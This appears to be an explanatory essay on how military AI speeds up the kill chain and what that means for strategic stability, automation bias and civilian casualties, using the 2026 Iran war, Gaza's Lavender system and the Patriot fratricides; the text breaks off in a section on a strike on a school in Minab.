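# Military AI, the speed of war and the stability of international order

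## The argument and the terms it needs

Military artificial intelligence is software that performs tasks for which armed forces once needed human judgement, such as recognising a vehicle in a satellite image, ranking possible targets or steering a drone. Armed forces want it largely for speed and scale. Many scholars and officials argue that striking faster and at more targets at once endangers more lives and weakens the arrangements that keep a crisis between states from becoming a war, and a war from becoming nuclear.

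Put that loosely, the argument is hard to accept or reject. It is easier to test as a chain of separate claims:

1. AI shortens the time between detecting a target and striking it.
2. It multiplies the targets that a force can find and attack.
3. Speed and volume together weaken the checks that people make before a strike.
4. Fast strikes raise the reward for attacking first, and they leave the other side less time to judge whether a warning of attack is real.
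5. Automated forces on opposing sides may react to each other and escalate before people can intervene, which would be a "flash war".
6. Competition spreads all of this from one military to the next and wears down restraint.

Records from recent wars can show much about how quickly armies now strike and how carefully people review targets beforehand. No two nuclear powers have yet fought each other with largely automated forces, so claims about first strikes, false warnings and flash wars have to rest on war games, Cold War near-misses and analogies. One step in the argument can also fail without refuting the rest. A fast missile strike can give the side that shoots first an advantage even if a careful officer has reviewed every target, and hasty targeting can kill civilians in a war that carries no nuclear risk.

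The risk of escalation also depends on the opponent. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) makes the pessimistic case at length, but accepts that its escalation mechanisms would not operate against an adversary without autonomous weapons. A war against a much weaker enemy therefore provides only limited evidence about nuclear rivals. The timing is also uncertain. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the tempo of war might eventually exceed what people can manage, but that this might take several decades.

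### Stability, escalation and order

Much of the vocabulary comes from nuclear strategy, and most of it depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. The usual example is submarines that carry ballistic missiles, which could still retaliate after a surprise attack on everything else because an enemy that cannot find them cannot destroy them. Counterforce means attacks on an opponent's weapons, above all its nuclear forces, rather than its cities. If counterforce looks likely to succeed, both sides have a reason to strike early. Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, describes how leaders who believe they can disarm an opponent may be tempted to strike, while leaders who fear such a strike may fire before they lose their weapons.

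Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressed to strike first or escalate because waiting seems too dangerous, though a state could still deliberately choose war. The superpowers weakened this stability during the Cold War by putting several independently aimed warheads on each missile. One such missile, fired first, could destroy several of the other side's missiles in their silos. Altmann and Sauer recount that this increased both the fear of a first strike and the pressure to launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads land ten to thirty minutes later. Washington and Moscow later made cutting such missiles a priority.

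Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, concludes that choices about deployment and doctrine can worsen or soften a technology's effects. He observes that an enemy is not tempted to strike first at American missile submarines it cannot see, although putting multiple warheads on the submarines' missiles may still add to its fears.

Scholars disagree on how much the term should cover. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automating nuclear systems, gives both a narrow definition, that no state has an incentive to launch a disarming first strike, and a broad one, that there is no military conflict of any kind between nuclear-armed states. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, defines it as the absence of pressure, much as above. Chyba adds arms-race stability, so a weapon that sets off an arms race without giving anyone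 a reason to shoot first is destabilising on Chyba's definition but not on the narrow one. Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, a review of a 2019 journal issue on emerging technology, found that the contributors used the term so differently that their results were hard to combine.

Crisis stability means that neither side in a confrontation is under pressure to attack first. In 1985 the US Office of Technology Assessment, a research body that served Congress, singled out weapons that would add incentives "to attack quickly before there is much time to collect reliable information". The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe applied the same thinking to tanks and aircraft. It aimed to reduce both alliances' forces to more equal levels, so that neither could mount a surprise attack or would need to fear one.

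Escalation is a move from peace to war, or from one level of war to a more destructive one. In a naval crisis between the United States and China, for example, escalation would be deliberate if one government sank a warship to show that it would not back down. Escalation is inadvertent if a government intends an act but does not foresee how the opponent will interpret it. James Johnson, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), describes American underwater drones ordered to threaten only China's non-nuclear attack submarines. China has few submarines with nuclear missiles, and its commanders might fear that the drones were hunting those. Escalation is accidental if it results from something nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised strike. Altmann and Sauer imagine control software that mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and counter-attacks.

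The distinction is clear to the side that acted, but the side under fire sees only the explosion and has to guess the intention behind it.

International order consists of the rules, institutions and balances of power that limit when and how states use force. One example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons beyond the states that already had them. AI could damage that order without making nuclear war more likely. Christof Heyns, as UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, said that remotely piloted drones make it easier for states to use deadly force on the territory of others. Altmann and Sauer expect this to become even easier as drones become faster, smaller and autonomous.

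### Who, or what, decides to strike

Armed forces describe an attack as a kill chain: find a target, identify it, approve the attack, strike, and assess the result. They can use AI at any of these steps, and the consequences depend heavily on which one.

A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions, but a person formally decides. For example, Johnson describes software that could draw up a flight plan for a hypersonic missile within minutes and pass it to a human for approval. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This definition follows a 2012 Pentagon directive.

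By that definition, autonomous weapons are older and more ordinary than the phrase "killer robots" suggests. Wired's *Are AI-Powered Killer Robots Inevitable?* (2020) describes armoured vehicles that detect an incoming rocket-propelled grenade and shoot it down, and US Navy ships whose Aegis combat system has an "Auto-Special" mode that does the same to incoming warheads. Altmann and Sauer would call such systems automatic, because they are stationary or mounted on a ship or trailer, fire at objects, and repeat programmed actions in a narrow setting. Altmann and Sauer reserve "autonomous" for weapons that operate for long periods in open, changing surroundings and may attack inhabited vehicles or individual people.

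They concede that the boundary is unclear, and in 2017 they wrote that weapons of the second sort were not yet operational. The war in Ukraine has since made the boundary harder to draw. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes Ukrainian weapons that continue on their own when jamming cuts their data link in the last kilometre, matching sensor data against a library of permitted targets. In the same conversation Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has written on the subject for years, objects to the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" because, he says, nobody knows what people mean by it.

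Human control also varies in strength. Military writers call a human "in the loop" when a person must approve each strike, and "on the loop" when a person can only stop one. If that person does not act because they are absent, distracted or unsure, the strike does not happen in the first case but goes ahead in the second.

An officer who has to approve or reject hundreds of recommendations may begin to approve them with hardly a look, particularly if the software has usually been right. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Because of it, a decision-support system can operate much like an autonomous weapon even though it formally requires human approval.

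Speed can take away people's power to stop a strike. In Wired's example, the vehicle fires its countermeasure before the crew is aware of the grenade, so the crew cannot intervene. Few people would object when the target is a grenade, but switching on such a system is a small act of pre-delegation, which means giving advance authority to use weapons, here to an automatic procedure and elsewhere perhaps to a lower commander. The term also applies to nuclear weapons, where the consequences of a wrong rule are far greater.

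### Where the argument came from

This reasoning predates military AI. In the late 1950s, the American strategists Albert Wohlstetter and Thomas Schelling wrote about surprise attack. Wohlstetter asked whether US forces could survive one, and Schelling showed how each side's fear of one could increase the other's. Later writers took from them the idea that a balance of forces is dangerous when it rewards acting quickly, whatever the size of the arsenals.

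Altmann and Sauer applied the idea to autonomous weapons. They argue that these weapons will spread easily, because autonomy is largely software, which is easy to copy or steal, and that the resulting arms race will make crises less stable. In their view, militaries that want to win at machine speed will give up the pauses in which people have caught false alarms, and swarms that are hard to defend against will give an advantage to whoever attacks first. They therefore want a treaty banning the deployment and use of such weapons.

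Horowitz is more guarded in *When Speed Kills* (2019). He weighs two properties of autonomous weapons, their potential for greater speed and for less human control, alongside deep uncertainty about what the weapons can do and how their owners have programmed them. In Grauer's summary, speed could encourage a first strike, but doubts about one's own weapons and about how the enemy's would respond could discourage it. Horowitz expected little disruption in peacetime over the short term and found the longer term less clear. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, he has also pointed out that fighting at machine speed may bring a quicker victory or a quicker defeat. A government that fears a quicker defeat has less reason to be patient.

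Johnson turned from autonomous weapons themselves to the mixing of conventional and nuclear forces. He argues that AI will help conventional weapons, especially drone swarms and hypersonic missiles, threaten an opponent's nuclear forces or appear to, which will raise the risk of inadvertent escalation between great powers. In his account, AI intensifies a trend it did not cause, since war was already speeding up and the two kinds of force were already mixing. He gives perception at least as much weight as capability, because a state that believes its submarines are exposed may act on that belief even if drones could never have found them.

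None of these articles reports an original experiment. Their arguments rest on history, strategic theory and what engineers expected to build. Such reasoning can credibly identify a danger, but it gives little indication of how large the danger is. The argument has changed little since. *Artificial Intelligence and Modern Warfare* (2025), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, again lists automation bias, opaque algorithms and compressed decision times as possible causes of inadvertent escalation.

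### The case that AI could be stabilising

Other scholars think the alarm is overdone, and some expect AI to help. A government with more and earlier information has less need to assume the worst. Recognizing a missile launch sooner could give leaders more time to think before impact, a benefit Horowitz (2026) lists alongside the dangers.

Proponents of autonomous weapons also point to human error. People at war are tired, angry and frightened, and they make fatal mistakes. Proponents hope that a machine with no fear and no instinct to save itself could hold its fire where a soldier would shoot, and could tell civilians from combatants more reliably.

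A bolder version of the argument extends to nuclear retaliation. *Out of the Loop Again* notes that very few scholars advocate automating nuclear use, but it cites a 2019 proposal by the analysts Lowther and McGiffin. They argued that hypersonic and stealthy weapons leave so little time to respond that the United States may need an automated strategic response system based on AI. This follows the logic of second-strike capability, which holds that an enemy would gain nothing by striking first if retaliation would follow however fast the attack came.

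Another objection is that very few technologies have fundamentally changed how states fight. Todd Sechser, Neil Narang and Caitlin Talmadge, who edited the journal issue that Grauer reviewed, make this historical argument and expect today's technologies to have mixed and even contradictory effects. Talmadge's study of the Cold War found that new weapons seldom created a reason to escalate by themselves, but sped up pressures that came from political and military choices. In the same issue, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used a formal model to argue that growing investment in cyber weapons would help attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern that might also hold for drone swarms. Nelson (2025), in *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?*, expects some new technologies to strengthen defences or to ease the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions look to its neighbour like preparations for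 attack. She thinks this is more likely if arms control limits the qualities of weapons as well as their numbers.

Much of the disagreement is about how militaries will behave. Both optimists and pessimists expect commanders to be reluctant to give up control, especially over nuclear weapons. Optimists expect this reluctance to keep unreliable systems out of service, but Johnson thinks fear of falling behind a rival could overcome it. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, allowed for both views in 2016. He said the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine, but that it might face a competitor more willing to do so and would then have to decide how best to compete.

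## How AI shortens the time from detection to strike

Armed forces were trying to strike faster long before they had AI. In the Second World War it could take weeks or months to photograph a site, study the pictures and assemble a file on the target, according to CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*, a commentary by two academics. In 1991 Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove off, and a launcher could be miles away by the time US forces worked out where the missile came from. The armed Predator drone, which the CIA used to kill an al-Qaeda leader in Yemen in 2002, carried both a camera and missiles, so nobody had to wait for a bomber to arrive.

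The cameras then produced more video than people could watch. The US Air Force was worried about this backlog by 2010, and much of AI's work in the kill chain is still clearing it.

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built for the US military. It came out of an effort Robert Work began in 2017 to bring machine learning into military operations. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes Maven as a decision-support system that gathers data from many sensors, highlights possible targets and carries a strike request through the chain of command. NATO acquired its own version in 2025, Arab News reports. By April 2026, according to CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026),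 the Pentagon had decided to make Maven a formal program of record, which normally brings a stable place in the budget.

### Stage by stage

A detailed breakdown of the kill chain has seven stages: find, identify, develop the target, approve, assign a weapon, strike and assess. AI can help at every stage, but much more at some than at others.

Image recognition is well suited to finding targets. Engineers train an algorithm on labelled pictures until it can mark the parts of a new image that resemble, say, a missile launcher, and analysts then look at the marked images first. Ukraine's former deputy defence minister Yuriy Myronenko told the BBC that AI was analysing more than 50,000 front-line video streams a month and putting the targets on a map. Image recognition doesn't bring a satellite overhead any sooner or find a launcher under a roof. The algorithms also work less well in conditions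 that differ from their training. Soldiers told Probasco's team that performance had dropped when the weather changed, and that they had to go back to the developers to improve it.

To identify an object, analysts compare different kinds of evidence, such as a radar return, an intercepted signal and a photograph. Software can match these by time and place, a process called sensor fusion, so that the analyst sees one object instead of three unrelated reports. Part of the time saved has little to do with AI. Probasco notes that without Maven, the army staffs who coordinate artillery and air strikes have no easy access to satellite data, and connecting them to it would save time even if the software recognised nothing. If the evidence is ambiguous, though, someone has to keep watching. A man who may or may not be a commander might have to be followed for hours before he does anything that shows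 whether he is one.

Developing a target means compiling a file on what the place is for, what stands nearby, which part to hit and what the enemy would lose. Ranking software can put the most urgent files first, and a language model can condense hundreds of reports into a page. An article in War on the Rocks, a site on defence policy, states that Maven, running Anthropic's model Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets in the 2026 war with Iran. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) says only that the military has "reportedly" used Maven and Claude. A quick summary will still repeat any outdated information in the files. Ranking also affects later stages, because a commander may never see the options the software placed at the bottom.

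At the approval stage, the software sends the file to the right officers and records their answers. This can save real time by removing phone calls and retyping, but people still have to judge whether to strike. In British practice, as War on the Rocks explains, a legal adviser considers whether a strike could comply with international law, and a policy adviser considers whether it should happen. The article gives the hypothetical example of an enemy commander in a compound where a strike would be lawful. The compound is close to a site of great cultural significance, the commander is talking to people who are quietly exploring a ceasefire, and he is about to leave. Software could present those facts in seconds, but somebody would still have to decide whether killing him was worth the collapse of the talks. Checking how the software reached its recommendation could also use up the time it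 had saved. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said that even human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Assigning a weapon is closer to ordinary scheduling. The staff need an aircraft or an artillery battery that is in range, carries a suitable munition and is available. Computers are good at such matching, though better matching will not help if no weapon is in range. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) expect automated target processing to make artillery respond much faster. Two of the three work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency. Their paper presents a design, and they acknowledge that public evaluations of complete planning systems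 remain limited.

The time the strike itself takes depends mostly on distance and speed. American B-2 bombers flew a 37-hour round trip from the United States to hit underground sites in Iran, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters on 2 March 2026 (transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, 2026). Targeting software can't shorten that flight. AI helps at this stage by letting some Ukrainian drones carry on through jamming. They fly no faster than others, but more of them should arrive, so the unit loses less time sending a second or third drone after the same vehicle.

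In the last stage, assessment, software can compare pictures taken before and after the attack, and Maven can store the results for the next planner. The software can't make the comparison until a drone or satellite takes the second picture. Even a clear image of a collapsed roof gives little evidence of whether the equipment in the basement still works.

### What a tenfold gain is worth

Suppose that a force needs 60 minutes to find a target, 120 to identify it, 180 to develop it, 30 to approve the attack and 30 to assign a weapon and strike. The figures are invented. The total is 420 minutes, or seven hours. Now suppose that AI makes identification and development ten times faster and changes nothing else:

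60 + 12 + 18 + 30 + 30 = 150 minutes

Making those two stages ten times faster has made the force 2.8 times faster overall. Even if AI cut them to nothing, the other three would still take 120 minutes, so the force could be at most 3.5 times faster. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the original time becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Here *p* is 300/420, or about 0.71, and *s* is 10.

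A commander who claims that AI has turned hours into seconds may therefore be right about one step, while the whole chain has sped up much less. It is also possible to underestimate the smaller gain. If the two accelerated stages were the ones that used to give a mobile launcher time to escape, cutting seven hours to two and a half could determine whether a strike hits it.

The calculation follows a single target, but a headquarters handles many at once, so the slowest stage limits how many it can process. Suppose sensors now supply plenty of candidates and one team works at each later stage. Before AI, the development team finished a file every three hours, and the approving officer, who needs 30 minutes per file, could easily keep up. With AI, a file arrives every 18 minutes. Over a 12-hour shift, the officer receives 40 files and can decide 24, leaving 16 waiting.

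The army can add more approving officers, let some targets go, or expect the officer to decide in 18 minutes. The software doesn't force the army to choose the last option, but that option requires no extra officers and gives up no targets, and everyone can see the backlog.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The most quoted figure on AI and targeting comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised the steps from finding a target to firing at it, first in simulations and finally with live rounds against practice targets, while developers revised the software every 90 days. Probasco reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 people and which many regard as the most efficient in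 US military history.

Probasco compared two separate organisations some twenty years apart, but people often misread the comparison as a cut in one organisation's staff. The CNA commentary, for instance, describes the corps as reducing a team of 2,000 to 20. The figure also measures labour, so doing similar work with a hundredth of the staff, though impressive, does not make a strike a hundred times faster.

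It is unclear how well the result would carry over to a war, because the 2003 cell worked against a real enemy while the corps was shooting at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one exercise in June 2023. The interviewees knew the system well, but many had built or championed it. Because Maven is in operational use, the study leaves out details an outsider would need to check the comparison.

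According to Probasco, Army leaders hope eventually to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting targets they dismiss as well as those they choose. If all 20 people in the cell did nothing else, each decision would get an average of 72 seconds of one person's time.

### The pace of strikes on Iran

These tools were used on a large scale in the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign as head of Central Command (CENTCOM), said in a CENTCOM video statement on 11 March that AI tools help his staff sift vast amounts of data and can "turn processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds". He added that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026) reports that he told a Pentagon briefing in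 April that his teams used AI every day and that humans were "always in the loop".

DefenseScoop points out that Cooper did not name the systems. He also did not say which processes he had in mind, though his mention of sifting data suggests the early, searching stages of the chain. He gave no time from detection to strike and did not compare the operation with a similar one without AI.

CENTCOM published a running count of targets. Defense One (2026) reported the total for the first day, *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours* (Phillips, 2026) gave the total for the first three days, and Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM Reports Strikes on Over 5,000 Iranian Targets in First Ten Days* (2026) gave the total for the first ten. The later totals come from successive editions of CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). All the totals are rounded, so the daily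 averages below are approximate.

| Point in the war | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous row | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | more than 1,000 | 1,000 | Defense One |
| 72 hours | more than 1,700 | 350 | Phillips |
| 10 days | more than 5,000 | 470 | Kurdistan24 |
| 12 March (day 13) | about 6,000 | 330 | CENTCOM |
| 28 March (day 29) | more than 11,000 | 310 | CENTCOM |
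| 6 April (day 38) | more than 13,000 | 220 | CENTCOM |

War on the Rocks divides the first day's 24 hours by its 1,000 strikes and gets roughly 86 seconds for each targeting decision. That average would be the time available only if one person made every decision in turn, starting on the morning of the war. Many officers can work in parallel, and much of the work was done beforehand. Caine said that the operation followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against these targets, and that strikes had hit hundreds of pre-planned ones. Analysts could have studied fixed targets, such as headquarters buildings, at leisure in 2025.

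After that day the average stayed below half of the opening figure. The drop is consistent with a force that first worked through a prepared list and then had to find new targets, but tired crews, dwindling munitions or a change of priorities could also explain it. The supply of aircraft probably mattered too. By 28 March CENTCOM was reporting more than 11,000 combat flights, about as many as the targets it had struck.

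But the prepared list cannot explain everything. Donald Trump reportedly told Axios on 11 March that there was "practically nothing left to target", yet the total more than doubled by 6 April. Staff must have kept adding targets or released ones they had been holding back. AI may have helped them, but the totals cannot show how much. A fair test would compare the time from first sighting to impact, with and without the software, for targets that appeared only during the war, such as moving launchers. CENTCOM's fact sheets contain no such data.

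Even less information is available for Israel. Some 57 hours into the operation, Caine said that Israel had separately flown hundreds of sorties against hundreds of targets. Those figures are too imprecise to calculate a rate, and they came from an ally's general rather than from Israel.

The evidence that AI speeds up the search through data is fairly good, because several accounts from people who use the systems support it and the mechanism is simple. But the time saved across a whole kill chain in wartime is unknown, at least outside the armed forces, and the most dramatic numbers come from commanders who had reason to advertise their success.

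### Whether institutions set the pace

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, question whether AI will speed up combat by replacing people. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, for example inferring from a blurred shape that a vehicle is a launcher. Judgement means deciding what matters and how much, such as how many civilian deaths would make the launcher not worth hitting. Data and judgement complement prediction, so when machine learning makes prediction easier, it raises the demand for good data and for people who can judge.

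Goldfarb and Lindsay's conclusion depends on the task. If commanders can state in advance exactly what should happen in each case, as they often can in logistics, one act of judgement can cover thousands of predictions and a machine can do the rest. If the cases vary too much, someone has to judge each one, so more predictions mean more work for more people, down to quite junior ranks. They think that war is mostly of this second kind and that its data are usually poor. They also expect a clever enemy to make things worse by feeding the software false data or changing how it fights. In the journal version of the argument, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they predict uncertainty, organisational friction and chronic controversy.

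Lindsay (2023) warns that automation may make administration unmanageably complex. *The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay, 2024) argues that AI is likely to make it harder to coordinate different kinds of forces in battle, so better prediction does not automatically make a military more effective.

The history of Maven gives them a good deal of support. Probasco calls building it "perhaps more of an organizational feat than a technical one". It took senior officers who protected the project, flexible contracts and at least 21 software companies. Some of the labour removed from the targeting cell had moved to engineers and contractors, who are not included in the count of 20. The years of planning before the Iran war also fit the theory, because that was when people collected the data and made many of the judgements.

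Iran also shows where the theory allows for very fast strikes. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that machines have the advantage when data are plentiful and the goal is clear, and a fixed missile base that analysts have watched for years comes close to meeting both conditions. An attacker with a long list of such targets can strike very quickly for a while. Goldfarb and Lindsay's objection carries more weight once the enemy has scattered and begun to hide.

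Although they wrote before language models entered the kill chain, by their definition a model that can draft an assessment of a strike's political effects is not supplying judgement. The model can predict how an ally would react, but someone still has to decide how much that reaction matters.

The objection offers limited reassurance because it shows that judgement is becoming more valuable, but not that armies will take the time to exercise it. Goldfarb and Lindsay are probably right that institutions set the pace, but an institution can choose to move fast. At the briefing where Caine described years of planning, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, promised "maximum authorities" and "no stupid rules of engagement". A military that thinks this way can clear a backlog of targets awaiting approval by asking fewer questions about each one.

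## How faster targeting affects who is killed

When officers ask fewer questions about each target, they let through some mistakes that they would otherwise have caught. The number of wrongful strikes depends on how many targets the staff and their software nominate, what share of those nominations are wrong, and what share of the wrong ones reviewers miss:

wrongful strikes = nominations × share wrong × share of errors missed

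A nomination counts as wrong here if the analysts misidentified the target, for example by mistaking a school for a barracks.

In an invented example, a force nominates 50 targets a day, 5% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors:

50 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.5 wrongful strikes a day

Software then raises the nominations to 1,000 a day, and the hurried reviewers catch only 20% of the errors:

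1,000 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 40 wrongful strikes a day

If the software also halves the error rate, to 2.5%, the force still makes 20 wrongful strikes a day. The table adds two more cases. Its last column assumes that the force strikes every target the reviewers approve, and that the reviewers never reject a correct one.

| Nominations a day | Share wrong | Errors caught | Wrongful strikes a day | Wrongful share of all strikes |
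|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 80% | 0.5 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 10 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 20% | 40 | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 20% | 20 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 20% | 8 | 0.8% |

If review stays as careful as before, the higher volume alone multiplies wrongful strikes by 20. Weaker review multiplies them by another four. In the bottom row, each strike is slightly less likely to be wrongful than in the top row, but the force makes 16 times as many wrongful strikes. With review this weak, the software could be wrong only once in 1,600 nominations if wrongful strikes were to return to one every two days.

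The three factors also affect each other. Ten officers reviewing 1,000 files in a 12-hour shift would have about seven minutes for each file, so higher volume is likely to weaken review unless the army adds staff. Very accurate software can also weaken review through automation bias.

The formula counts a wrongful strike on an empty warehouse the same as one on a crowded school. It also leaves out civilians whose deaths a commander foresaw and accepted when attacking a real military target. In some wars, these civilians may outnumber the victims of mistaken identity.

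### What experiments show about review

Automation bias affects the last factor, the share of errors that reviewers miss. Psychologists divide the resulting errors into errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which they follow its incorrect recommendation.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students carry out simulated flight tasks that included watching a set of gauges. Half of the students had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid that also monitored the gauges. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it missed the event about 40% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though accurate gauges in front of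 them contradicted it.

These were students at a simulator, but Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had found similar errors among professional airline pilots in 1998. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer mistakes.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied automation bias in a military setting. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents identified aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm, while people who knew a little relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Reliance also varied with the difficulty of the task and with how competent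 the adviser was said to be.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) later repeated the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets trusted the algorithm more appropriately, which supports the hope that training can keep human review genuine. But only 45% of the cadets invited took part, and they were not yet officers. They answered a survey for a little course credit, taking a median of 12 minutes, and their mistakes put no lives at risk.

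None of these studies tests how well people review the 500th file of a shift, though Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which time pressure made automation bias more likely. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently very accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. If this holds for targeting, halving the software's error rate could help less than expected, because reviewers might miss a larger share of the remaining errors. The experiments are convincing evidence that human checks can weaken when a machine is involved, but they don't measure how much checks weaken in a real targeting cell.

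### Trusting and distrusting the machine in combat

In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in the Iraq war. The Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks incoming objects, classifies them and recommends or launches an interceptor. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew. According to the British defence ministry's inquiry, the system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, the Tornado's friend-or-foe signal was probably not working, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had tracked as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

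Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of machine and human failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid, which went uncorrected because units habitually deferred to the automated settings. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown tens of thousands of missions in a theatre with dozens of Patriot units, giving the system millions of chances to misjudge a friendly plane. Even a very rare failure was therefore likely to kill someone.

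Distrusting a machine's output can be deadlier than trusting it. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. A reviewer who rejects more of the machine's output will therefore catch more of its errors but also add some of their own.

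A late check can still catch an AI error. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* recounts a case from the spring of 2026, also reported by CNN. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to interpret intelligence about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed Americans were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found the mistake.

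The analyst had also used AI to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, which officers are used to trusting, so a reader could not easily tell a chatbot's guess from an analyst's conclusion. The officials had time to look again because a ship moves slowly and they had only one to consider.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza is the best-known case of software being used to select targets in large numbers, though the facts are disputed. The journalist Yuval Abraham described two systems in articles for +972 Magazine and Local Call in November 2023 and April 2024, relying largely on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

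Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said publicly that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the 2021 war, he said, a machine produced 100 a day, and the military attacked half of them.

Abraham's sources said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. An internal check of a sample put its error rate at about 10%. The people wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants and men who shared a militant's name. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

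If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours. Being on the list did not mean a person had been attacked, and nobody has published how many of the wrongly marked people the military attacked.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must independently confirm that each target meets the legal requirements.

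Citing 2024 reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, Kahn and colleagues also think that the early accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that what happened reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders had decided to require. That explanation shifts responsibility to the commanders but doesn't make the practice any safer. A commander who accepts a one-in-ten chance that a man is not a militant has chosen an error rate, and software lets the army apply it to thousands of people.

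Abraham's sources also said that the military allowed officers to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior militant. The military denied breaking the rule of proportionality, which prohibits attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military gain. If the sources were right, many of the civilian deaths came from strikes on correctly identified men. Better identification would not have prevented those deaths, because they followed from a policy on whom to attack and how many civilian deaths to accept. Software could still have contributed to them by finding many junior militants whom it had never before been worth an analyst's time to find.

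### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation said two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation.

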